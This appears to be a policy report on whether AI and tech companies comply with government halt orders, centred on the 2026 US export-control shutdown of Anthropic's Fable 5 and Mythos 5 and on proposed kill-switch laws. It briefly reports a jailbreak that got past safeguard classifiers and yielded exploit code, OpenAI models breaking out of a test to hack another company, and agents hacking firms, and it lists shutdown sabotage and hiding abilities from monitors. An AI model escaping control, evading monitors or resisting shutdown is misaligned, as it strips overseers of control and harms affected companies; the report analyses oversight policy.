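In a letter of 27 January, X's Brazilian subsidiary argued that xAI ran Grok, that the companies were legally separate, and that it had no technical or legal means of intervening. A week earlier, the ANPD (2026) had concluded in a technical note that X had deliberately built Grok into its platform and so could not be a neutral intermediary. The ANPD also pointed out that, in an earlier inquiry, X had rated Grok's general safety risks as minimal and described safeguards that covered only text.

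In 2024, Elon Musk, who controls X and xAI, refused to obey a Brazilian Supreme Court order to suspend certain X accounts. The court suspended X throughout the country and took money for X's fines from the bank accounts of Starlink, Musk's satellite internet company. X returned that October after complying and paying. The dispute was about political speech, and X had not yet merged with xAI, but it is a clear example of a frontier developer's owner openly defying an order.

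### Clearview AI and the unpaid fines

Clearview AI, based in New York, has collected billions of photographs from the internet and lets police forces search them by face. European regulators ordered it to stop collecting pictures of their countries' residents and to delete those it had. Italy, Greece and France each fined it €20 million in 2022, and the Netherlands fined it €30.5 million in 2024. France had also threatened a penalty of €100,000 for each day of delay, and in 2023 it demanded a further €5.2 million.

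Clearview does not appear to have paid any of these fines, which total about €96 million. It says that it has no office or customers in the EU and that the GDPR does not apply to it. In October 2025, the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint against the company and its managers and accused Clearview of ignoring the EU's regulators.

In Britain, Clearview appealed against a fine of £7.5 million. A tribunal cancelled the fine in 2023 because the company served only foreign law enforcement and security agencies. In October 2025, a higher tribunal ruled that the British regulator had jurisdiction and sent the case back.

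European regulators have no easy way to make Clearview comply. It has no European licence to revoke or bank account to seize, and blocking its service in a country would achieve nothing because regulators object to the photographs in its database. The Dutch regulator said in 2024 that it would investigate whether it could hold the company's directors personally liable. Managers who want to travel to Europe might take that threat more seriously than another fine on the company.

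### What the firms actually stopped

"Complying" meant quite different things in these cases.

| What stops | Example | What continues | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service in one country | OpenAI in Italy | The same model everywhere else | Users can hide their location |
| Training on certain data | X in Ireland | Models already trained on it | Outsiders cannot easily check |
| One feature | Grok's images of real people | The rest of the service | Users can reword their requests |
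| The model's own ability to do something | No clear example | A retrained model | Retraining is slow and may not work fully |

A company can quickly block access from a country and just as quickly restore it. Disabling a feature can be harder, as X found, because the developer has to recognise every request for the forbidden result. Changing the model is harder still, and none of these orders clearly forced a developer to do it. A country block would give little protection against a dangerous ability, such as designing weapons, because a user in any other country could still misuse it.

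### Why some firms obeyed, and what that says about their home markets

The firms that obeyed had more to lose in the jurisdictions that issued the orders. Meta and X had staff, subsidiaries and advertising customers there, while Clearview had almost nothing and DeepSeek had users but no local office. OpenAI complicates this explanation because it obeyed Italy's order even though it had no recognised EU establishment in March 2023. It had paying subscribers and plans to grow across Europe, though, and other European regulators were watching how it responded. Wanting to do business in a place may matter more than already having an office there.

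The demands were also mostly narrow. OpenAI could reopen in Italy after publishing notices, adding forms and asking users their age. Meta had to send notifications and shorten a form. Neither company had to abandon a model, and four weeks out of the Italian market cost OpenAI little compared with a possible fine based on its worldwide turnover.

A sceptic could fairly object that leaving a small market is weak evidence of what a company would do at home. An American developer ordered to withdraw its best model throughout the United States would lose far more customers, and competitors could take them within days. It would also have more political allies to call on, as Uber did in Texas. On that view, OpenAI's deference to Italy resembles Airbnb's acceptance of New York's rules, which affected about 1% of Airbnb's revenue.

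But a home government can also do much more to a company that refuses, because it can directly reach the company's executives, bank accounts, offices and data centres. Italy could reach few of OpenAI's. Clearview's record fits this. In May 2022, while European regulators were fining it without effect, the company settled a lawsuit in Illinois by agreeing to stop selling access to its face database to most private businesses across the United States. It kept its police customers, so even at home it did not give up its main business.

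## The United States order to Anthropic in June 2026

On 12 June 2026, officials in the United States, where Anthropic is based, asked the company to withdraw its two newest models, and it did not agree. They sent a formal order that evening, and within five hours Anthropic had switched both models off for every customer worldwide.

### The release and Amazon's warning

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday, 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share one model, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, so the company gave it only to trusted organisations that would use it to defend their own systems. Fable 5 was for the general public, and Anthropic added classifiers to stop it from helping with cyberattacks. Classifiers are smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation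 and block dangerous requests. A jailbreak is a way of getting past such safeguards, often by wording a request unusually.

Officials were already uneasy about who had access to Mythos. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the government approved a list of 111 organisations, to which Anthropic later added about 50. One addition was reportedly a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said that the government asked Anthropic to cut off a global telecommunications company and that Anthropic quickly did so. According to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), the White House said it had threatened export controls over the matter, while a source close to Anthropic said the company had acted without any such threat. Either way, Anthropic had complied with an official request only weeks before the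 June order, when it stood to lose a single customer.

Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors and resells its models. Amazon's researchers tested Fable 5 that week, found a jailbreak and told Anthropic. On Thursday, 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on a call with White House officials about something else. They referred him to the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all frontier models, not only Anthropic's. At least five other companies contacted officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*.

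### Friday, 12 June

On Friday officials told Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had three calls with a group that included Bessent, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross. According to The AI Daily Brief's summary of a Politico report, Amodei asked for more time and information but would not commit to taking the model down. Bessent warned him that he was making a bad decision.

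Lutnick then phoned Amodei at President Trump's direction to say that a letter imposing export controls was on its way, a US official said in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived*. Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, and users had lost access by about 10 p.m. Anthropic's other models stayed on sale.

The two sides have given different accounts of that day. David Sacks, an AI adviser to the administration, posted that Amodei had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, according to Nolan (2026) in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*. A senior official told Politico that the controls came only after "begging them for hours to work with us" (quoted in Bracy, *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*).

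| Question | Officials' account | Anthropic's account |
|---|---|---|
| Had the government accepted the release? | The company knew a jailbreak was possible and released Fable anyway | The government explicitly approved the release |
| When did talks begin on 12 June? | Early on Friday, and they lasted for hours | Officials first asked for Amodei around noon |
| What did officials want? | A fix or a withdrawal | Both models offline within 90 minutes |
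| How did Anthropic respond? | It refused | It did not refuse to resolve the issue |
| What evidence did officials have? | Amazon's findings, reviewed by the National Security Agency (NSA) | Officials gave only verbal evidence and no details of the threat |

How obedient Anthropic looks depends on when the 90-minute deadline was set. A source at the company told Axios that officials set it in a call at 1 p.m. If so, it expired at 2:30, almost three hours before the letter arrived, and Anthropic missed an informal deadline but obeyed a formal order. The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown* ties the deadline to the letter instead. Anthropic would then have had until about 6:50 p.m. and missed the deadline by roughly three hours. The earlier time is more likely, because it came from someone at the company and Herrera and Nolan also place the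 deadline before the export controls. Even if the later time is right, three hours is a short delay in shutting down a service that Anthropic said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

The accounts of whether officials tried to cooperate first are easier to reconcile. Even by Anthropic's timeline, more than four hours passed between the 1 p.m. call and the letter, so officials spent part of the day seeking a voluntary withdrawal. An executive who asks for more time without promising to act can say that he didn't refuse, even if the official waiting for an answer reasonably considers it a refusal.

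Anthropic's complaint about the evidence was partly justified. Officials had told the company little, and the letter gave no details of the security concern. But Amazon had already reported the jailbreak to Anthropic, and on the night of the order Anthropic said it had reviewed a report that it believed had prompted the government's action. It probably knew which technique was at issue, though not why officials thought it so dangerous. According to Nolan, Semafor reported that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak. It was unclear what evidence supported that suspicion, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised Chinese access in their conversations.

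### An export rule used as a halt order

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, a private notice that one company now needs an export licence. The requirement applies immediately, without the public consultation that a new regulation usually involves. Commerce has fairly regularly sent such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. It had never used export controls to cut off access to an AI model.

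Lutnick's letter required a licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The requirement could apply inside the United States because the "deemed export" rule treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign person there as an export to that person's home country. The rule exempts US citizens and lawful permanent residents. The letter threatened criminal charges and civil penalties, PYMNTS reported.

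The order's legal basis was doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Lutnick cited a rule on military-intelligence uses by specified countries, including Russia and China, yet restricted people from every country. He also cited a power to impose interim controls on emerging technology.

Whether using a hosted model counts as an export is less clear, since the customer never receives the weights. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security said in 2016 that a technology is not released merely because someone could access it. It has also treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, takes the bill as a sign that lawmakers thought existing law did not cover remote access.

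Some arguments supported Commerce. Its regulations define technology to include information needed to develop or use controlled items, so an answer that helped someone build a cyberweapon might qualify. Foreign competitors can also partly copy a model by training their own on its answers. Rozenshtein considered the legal framework at least plausible on its face, but Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground".

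Anthropic did not challenge the order in court, but one of its customers did. Legion LegalTech, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued the government on 23 June and said the shutdown had done "existential" harm to its business, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). The government lifted the controls a week later.

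### Was the worldwide shutdown over-compliance?

Anthropic said it cut off Americans too because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. In *Thought for the week*, Brian Hengesbaugh, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, also attributed the wider shutdown to the possible consequences of noncompliance.

Anthropic did more than the text of the order required, but probably no more than officials wanted. The US official told Axios that Amodei phoned Lutnick after reading the letter and said it effectively meant taking the models offline, and Lutnick replied that this was the goal. The exchange fits the demand earlier that day for a withdrawal rather than a ban on foreigners. Officials may have had no direct power to order a general withdrawal of an AI model, but they got one by restricting access by nationality, because Anthropic could not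 tell its users apart by nationality.

Anthropic's inability to check nationality explains why it shut Americans out on the first night better than why it kept them out for the following two weeks. With more time, it might have asked its American customers for proof of citizenship and reopened to them. The law firm HSF Kramer noticed that the company changed its privacy policy during the shutdown to say it might collect data on citizenship and nationality, presumably because of the order. But Anthropic did not reopen Fable 5 to verified Americans before the controls ended. Doing so would have been lawful under the letter but would have defeated Lutnick's purpose during negotiations.

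There is little reason to think Anthropic's total shutdown was mainly a bargaining tactic. The company acted within hours and apologised to customers, and Lutnick had told it that he wanted the models off. A total shutdown can be a bargaining tactic, as Uber and Lyft showed in California in 2020, and Anthropic's did bring complaints from American customers who would have kept their access under a narrower one.

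Customers could see that Fable had disappeared, but outsiders could not check whether Anthropic had also cut off access for its own foreign employees, whom the order covered. In its two June announcements, the company did not explain how it kept those employees off the models.

### Eighteen days of negotiation

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend. Sacks wrote that the problem "should be easily resolved", but by Tuesday, 16 June, the talks had reached an impasse. Nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the controls, arguing that they deprived defenders of good tools.

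On 18 June, two Democratic and two Republican members of Congress sent Lutnick twelve questions, which Rep. Liccardo's office published as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”* (2026). They asked whether officials had first requested a voluntary pause, what tests they had relied on, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the requirement lifted. A company that doesn't know the conditions for lifting a halt order can still obey it, but cannot easily work towards meeting them.

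Anthropic's engineers initially tried to show that they had already solved the problem and were only refining the changes. The US official told Axios that two agencies disagreed: the NSA, which specialises in electronic intelligence and code-breaking, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body for AI models. Anthropic had to make further fixes before the heads of the various agencies gradually approved them.

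The main fix was a new classifier trained to recognise the technique that Amazon had found. According to Anthropic, it blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases and sends the request to an older model, Opus 4.8. It also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Anthropic did not retrain or permanently withdraw the underlying model.

On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). These were more than 100 US companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards than Fable 5, but it returned first because the government could approve its users by name. Fable 5, which had been available to anyone, stayed offline.

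Lutnick also wrote that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for the models, but did not elaborate, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Four days later Commerce lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July. On 9 July, Mythos 5 was still available only to a narrow set of American organisations.

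When it announced Fable's return, Anthropic made four public commitments:

- It would give government testers earlier access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, together with their safeguards.
- It would quickly tell officials about significant jailbreaks and share its fixes for testing.
- It would provide staff and computing power for joint security research.
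- It would work on a shared, voluntary security standard for frontier developers.

These commitments go well beyond fixing the reported jailbreak. Some of the commitments extended existing arrangements, since Anthropic had worked with government testers for almost two years. Most could be fulfilled only after the controls had ended. The Commerce Department could quickly reimpose the controls by sending Anthropic another letter, whereas Italy's data protection authority had much less leverage over OpenAI once it let ChatGPT return.

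### How serious was the flaw?

Rozenshtein quoted Sacks as saying that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Sacks also accused Anthropic of putting its consumer product ahead of safety. On 12 June Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow and said it essentially consisted of asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. The weaknesses Fable found were minor and already known, and other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too.

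On 30 June Anthropic said that in one case Fable had also produced code showing how to exploit a weakness, a detail it had left out of its first statement. Anthropic tested eight other models, including its own Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and said all eight could produce the same demonstration. It also said CAISI's researchers had tested its old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

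Most of the outside experts who spoke publicly agreed with Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read Amazon's report and said the government's response was out of proportion to its contents. However, she had received the report from Anthropic. Anthropic's comparison tests show only that other models could do what Amazon got Fable to do, and officials were also worried about what else the underlying model could do if someone got past its safeguards. One official told Axios that other models on the market did not match Mythos. This would explain why the government left GPT-5.5 alone, but it isn't evidence that Amazon's technique unlocked those more dangerous abilities, and Anthropic said it did not.

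Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House hearing in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). He said that CAISI carries out such assessments. If Jassy's warning prompted the evaluation, officials had at most about a day to complete it before sending the letter. They may also have relied on earlier work, since the NSA was reportedly pressing for export controls before Fable came out.

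Kessler also said that no interagency review had taken place and that the law did not require one. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but Commerce can impose a new licence requirement by letter without their formal approval. This lets Commerce act very quickly, but it leaves fewer people to catch a mistake. Some critics suspected that the government was punishing Anthropic for its separate dispute with the Pentagon. Sacks denied this.

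### The voluntary review and OpenAI's request

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, ten days before the order to Anthropic. It set up a voluntary system in which developers could give the government up to 30 days to examine a powerful model before release. The executive order expressly did not create a licensing requirement, according to HSF Kramer. Anthropic welcomed it, then released Fable a week later, before agencies had set up the review process, The Decoder reported. Administration officials complained to Axios that the company had failed to "honor" the executive order. Anthropic had, however, given the government a preview of the model.

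Later that month, officials at two White House offices asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, according to Gizmodo's *The Government Boot Is Coming Down on AI*. OpenAI had already shared a plan for a gradual release, but Lutnick phoned its chief executive, Sam Altman, and advised against releasing the model even gradually until other agencies had approved it. On 26 June, OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) announced a preview limited to a small group of partners whose names the company had shared with the government. OpenAI said it was limiting access at the government's request and that such a process should not become "the long-term default".

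About 20 partners received the preview while CAISI tested the model and OpenAI sent staff to Washington to answer its questions. Quartz (2026) reported that the government approved a general release, which began on 9 July. Altman described the process as a "collaborative back and forth". He had told employees that the government would approve access customer by customer. Such an arrangement is close to a licensing system, although no law required OpenAI to take part.

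OpenAI accepted a request similar to one Anthropic had resisted two weeks before. The order to Anthropic probably influenced this decision, because OpenAI now knew what officials might do if it refused. One person familiar with the dispute had told Axios that "companies will not screw with the White House". But the request to OpenAI was also easier to accept, because it meant delaying a release rather than taking a model away from existing users, and OpenAI had already planned to start gradually.

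Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the executive order's process. Although the review is formally voluntary, this threat leaves companies little freedom to decline it.

### What Anthropic's obedience is worth as evidence

Officials first asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable, and it declined. When they ordered it to, it withdrew the model within five hours. The company hadn't changed its mind about the flaw, but its managers now faced possible prosecution. It complied even though it thought the order was wrong and had respectable legal arguments against it. Uber, by contrast, kept operating after Pennsylvania issued a cease-and-desist order in 2014, although it had less reason to doubt that order.

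Legal force was not the only difference between the request and the order. By 5:21 p.m. Amodei had also spent hours hearing how strongly senior officials felt, and he knew from Lutnick that the president was behind the decision, so he might have given way to a further request that evening. But the first calls had involved several of the same officials and had failed, so the letter's legal force is the most likely reason the order succeeded when the request had not.

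Anthropic also had fairly little to lose by obeying. Fable had been on sale for only three days, so few businesses could have come to depend on it, and customers could use Opus 4.8 instead. Officials said they would remove the restrictions once the company had dealt with their concerns, according to Wingrove and Metz. OpenAI's most obvious rival to Fable was also held back until 9 July, which limited how many customers Anthropic could lose to it. An order to withdraw every Claude model for a year, by contrast, would have threatened the whole company.

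Defying the order, by contrast, could have done Anthropic serious financial harm. The company had recently raised money at a valuation of $965 billion and filed confidentially to go public. Bove argued that open conflict with the administration could obstruct the listing. Airbnb had a similar reason to settle with San Francisco before it went public. A developer with no plans to list, or with an owner who cared less about investors, would have had less to fear from a public fight.

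Anthropic was also unusually sympathetic to halt orders in principle. Days before the order, Amodei had published an essay arguing that the government should be able to block the deployment of dangerous models, and the company repeated this view even while objecting to this particular order. It would have looked foolish if it had ignored the first one. A developer that considers all such orders illegitimate might behave differently, although OpenAI, which disliked the review process, also cooperated.

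The episode also did not show what a developer would do if negotiation failed. HSF Kramer advises companies facing similar orders to consider whether cooperation would work better and faster than a lawsuit, and Anthropic had its models back in less time than many courts take to decide a case. If the talks had continued into the autumn, Anthropic could have sought a stay by arguing that access to a hosted model is not an export.

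## Powers to halt an AI model, in force and proposed

Congress has never passed a law that lets the government order a dangerous AI model off the market, so the Commerce Department used an export rule against Anthropic in June 2026. The European Union does have such a law, and China can refuse a model before its public release. California and New York regulate frontier developers but cannot stop them from offering a model. Since July, when OpenAI's models broke out of a test and hacked another company, American politicians and Anthropic itself have proposed several powers to halt a model. The proposals differ mainly in how much harm would justify an order and whether a judge would have to approve it first.

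### The European Union

The EU AI Act applies to developers of general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots. Under *Article 93*, the European Commission may ask a developer to "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". This is formally a request, but a developer that ignores it risks a fine. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, puts the maximum at 3% of worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher.

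Oddly, the article sets a lower bar for withdrawing a model than for reducing its risks. The Commission can ask for measures to reduce a risk only if an evaluation of the model has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about large-scale harm in the EU. For a withdrawal, the request need only be "necessary and appropriate", though judges would probably also ask whether a milder measure would have worked. A developer can challenge a Commission decision in the EU's General Court, but the decision stays in force unless the court suspends it.

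The Commission has had these powers since 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments described in Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), came into force just before then. It postponed the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, but did not change the August date for general-purpose models, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Models released before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply. Fable 5 and its competitors were released after August 2025, so the Commission could already act against them.

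The Commission is unlikely to act quickly. Article 93 sets no deadline, and the Commission's AI Office prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues". If a developer offers during a formal dialogue to reduce a risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter. The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By mid-October it was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their agents had hacked other firms, although lawyers disputed whether the Act covered this (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). In early December it was still assessing the companies' replies. The first formal proceedings could open this month (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

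Staffing is part of the problem. Christoph describes the unit that oversees the riskiest models as small, and cites a recommendation that the office have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The office has ways to find out what companies leave out of their reports. It can demand access to a model, including its source code, under the European Commission's *Article 92*. It has also opened a whistleblower channel, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

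In an emergency, a European privacy regulator might still be faster, as Italy's was with ChatGPT. But it can act only if the company has misused personal data.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. Developers must also report serious incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) called this a "very light-touch approach". Lawmakers had cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million to reduce opposition.

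SB 53 gives officials no power to halt a model, even if they learn that it is helping someone build a biological weapon. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to keep the technical ability to shut a model down, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. SB 53 dropped that requirement, as the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted in an earlier analysis.

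SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own published plans. If a company's plan says it will withdraw a model that proves too dangerous, and the company then keeps selling it, the state can seek a penalty. But the company writes the plan and can change it, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

California can still sue under other laws. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, did so in November 2026, seeking to hold OpenAI responsible for cyberattacks by the company's agents, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026).

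Like California's law, New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027, does not let anyone order a model withdrawn. The legislature's original version would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban. Under the final law, developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours, and the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

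### China

China controls generative AI mainly before release. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before it offers the public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion. Regulators can order a company to suspend its service if it breaks the rules and will not correct the problem, or if the case is serious. They can also have foreign services blocked. A company may sue, but the order normally stays in force during the lawsuit.

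Compliance Week's *China's "Mythos moment" is coming. Its release gate is already built* (2026) suggests in its title that China's release controls could hold back a dangerous model. They probably could, because regulators would not first have to prove harm to a judge. But officials designed the assessment largely to control what chatbots tell the public, and the rules exempt models that a company uses only internally.

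A safety framework from TC260, China's cybersecurity standards committee, covers weapons of mass destruction and loss of control over AI, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025). The framework calls for agreed guidelines on catastrophic risks, but such guidelines would fall well short of a tested shutdown procedure.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the most detailed American proposal on 23 July 2026. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a developer to cut off users, suspend particular accounts or shut a model down. The secretary would first have to consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. The bill covers companies that earn at least $500 million a year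 from AI systems whose computing cost more than $100 million.

An order would apply while the company contested it. The company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and the request would fail if the secretary didn't answer within five days. The company could also petition the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., within 60 days of the order. California's suspension of Cruise followed much the same sequence.

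To guard against concealment, the bill would also require a developer to confirm that it had carried out the order. The government would then have to check, using audits, inspections or data from the company's systems. Portland could not inspect Uber's systems in 2014, so it had to catch drivers one at a time.

A company could owe up to $20 million a day for ignoring an order and up to $2 million a day for other violations. The secretary could impose these penalties only after notice and an opportunity for a hearing, and would have to consider any good-faith efforts to comply. The bill contains no prison terms, but the secretary could refer a case to the attorney general, who could ask a court for an injunction.

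The weak point is the finding that the secretary must make. An incident must already have happened, and the bill lists four kinds:

- someone or something sabotages an instruction to shut the system down;
- the system acts in a way its developer did not intend and causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage;
- the system hides its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
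- its developer or operator loses control of it.

None of these clearly describes the flaw in Fable 5, which Amazon's researchers found by testing the model, so on the evidence made public, Lieu's bill would not have authorised the June shutdown. Lieu nevertheless cites the shutdown in support of his bill. He argues that Washington "had to improvise with a blunt trade instrument never designed for AI emergencies", and his criticism of the instrument is fair.

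The bill may not cover OpenAI's July incident either, because it excludes anything during "structured testing". OpenAI said its models hacked the AI company Hugging Face during an internal evaluation (Roll Call, *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). The government could argue that the test ended when the models got out. A company facing a shutdown would argue that it had not, so Congress would do better to settle the question in the bill. Lieu has also said that the bill as written does not affect open-weight models (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu).

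### Other plans in Congress

In September, Senate Majority Leader John Thune and Senator Ted Cruz, both Republicans, and Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, were drafting a bill that would let the government block the release of an unsafe model. A company could challenge the decision in federal court, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The draft would also override state AI laws. The negotiators had not published a text or settled how much power the government would get, so it is unclear how quickly an order could take effect or what penalty a company would face for ignoring it.

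The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from Democrat Lori Trahan and Republican Jay Obernolte, would let the government halt the deployment of dangerous models, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026). Other bills focus on testing. Senator Mark Warner's would require developers to submit models to the National Security Agency for review and penalize those that refuse, according to Faegre Drinker (2026). Senator Josh Hawley's would have the Energy Department do the testing and would impose fines of at least $1 million a day, according to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025).

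*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would go much further. It would outlaw AI that matches or exceeds human abilities "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Work on advanced AI would stop until a new federal agency had written its rules. Individuals who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". The bill's definition of superintelligence is so broad that a prosecutor could argue some existing models already meet it.

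Developers of advanced AI would then need the new department's permission to train a model, and would have to give it complete access to their data centres and software. This is the only congressional halt proposal described here that clearly threatens individuals with prison. Violators could also lose the right to work in the industry for ten years, according to *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026). Like California's driverless-car permits, the proposal would require the company to act first rather than the regulator, because a company without a permit would be breaking the law from its first day of training.

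The bill gained attention after the November elections. Representative Yassamin Ansari called for the incoming Democratic majority to put a pause on advanced AI development at the top of its agenda "on day one". Wilkins notes that moderate Democrats may not agree. None of these bills has become law, and any that Congress does not pass before its term ends in early January will have to be reintroduced.

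### California's November report

Newsom has partly changed his mind since his 2024 veto. In September 2026 he ordered state agencies to draft new safety rules and revived the idea of a kill switch (Kuang, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, 2026). The resulting report, published on 18 November, recommends that the state be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). According to Lost Coast Outpost, the power would apply when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong.

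Developers would have to show that they can shut their models down, and would have to report critical safety incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days. The state could also limit the use of AI to design more powerful AI.

These are recommendations, so legislators would still have to decide what counts as an emergency, how a company could appeal and what the penalty for refusing would be. They can introduce bills from 7 December. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, who takes office in January, has promised to move quickly, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). But if Congress overrides state AI rules, a developer that dislikes California's shutdown power may be able to outlast it, as Uber and Lyft outlasted Austin's fingerprint rule.

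### What Anthropic and OpenAI want

In October Anthropic confirmed that it was circulating a draft federal bill. The bill would let the Commerce Department ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to suspend a model, but only if the model posed an imminent threat of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The threat would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. No other federal department or official could suspend a model's development, release or internal use. The bill would also override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

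Anthropic took a similar position in California. In a letter to Governor Newsom dated 15 October, it proposed that independent evaluators report dangers to the state attorney general. If the attorney general saw a near-term risk of catastrophic harm, a court could pause the model's release, its use inside the company or its further development, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block*. Anthropic agreed that every leading developer should be able to shut its models down quickly, but warned that a law covering only shutdowns could give false comfort. It favoured narrower steps, such as cutting off a single customer or AI agent.

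OpenAI sent its own recommendations five days later. It supported shutdown controls and auditors working inside AI companies, but did not endorse court orders to block risky models. That doesn't mean it would ignore such an order. In June, it had delayed GPT-5.6 at the government's request, without an order.

Anthropic's proposals are a real concession, because few companies ask for a law that would let a court stop their research. They also suit the company, whose draft would probably have prevented the June order by requiring Commerce to get a judge's approval and prove that a catastrophe was imminent. If a judge had accepted Anthropic's view that the flaw was minor, the models would have stayed on sale.

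### Official first or judge first

Lieu's bill and California's report would let an official halt a model immediately, with any dispute heard afterward. Anthropic wants a judge to decide before a model is halted.

The main argument for acting before a hearing is speed. An AI agent breaking into hospitals' computers can do a great deal of harm in the days lawyers need to prepare a case. The June letter worked within five hours, while California's case against Tesla, which required a hearing first, took more than two years.

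Judges can act faster than that, issuing temporary restraining orders within hours, sometimes without hearing the other side. In Ireland, filing a case was enough to make X give way within two days. A regulator with its evidence ready might therefore lose only a day by going to a judge first.

The reason to involve a judge is that an order could be mistaken or vindictive. Some critics suspected a political motive behind the June order, and a judge would at least have demanded evidence to justify the order. But the government may be unable to prove that a catastrophe is imminent even when the danger is real, because nobody fully understands what a new model can do. Anthropic's high threshold would make that problem worse.

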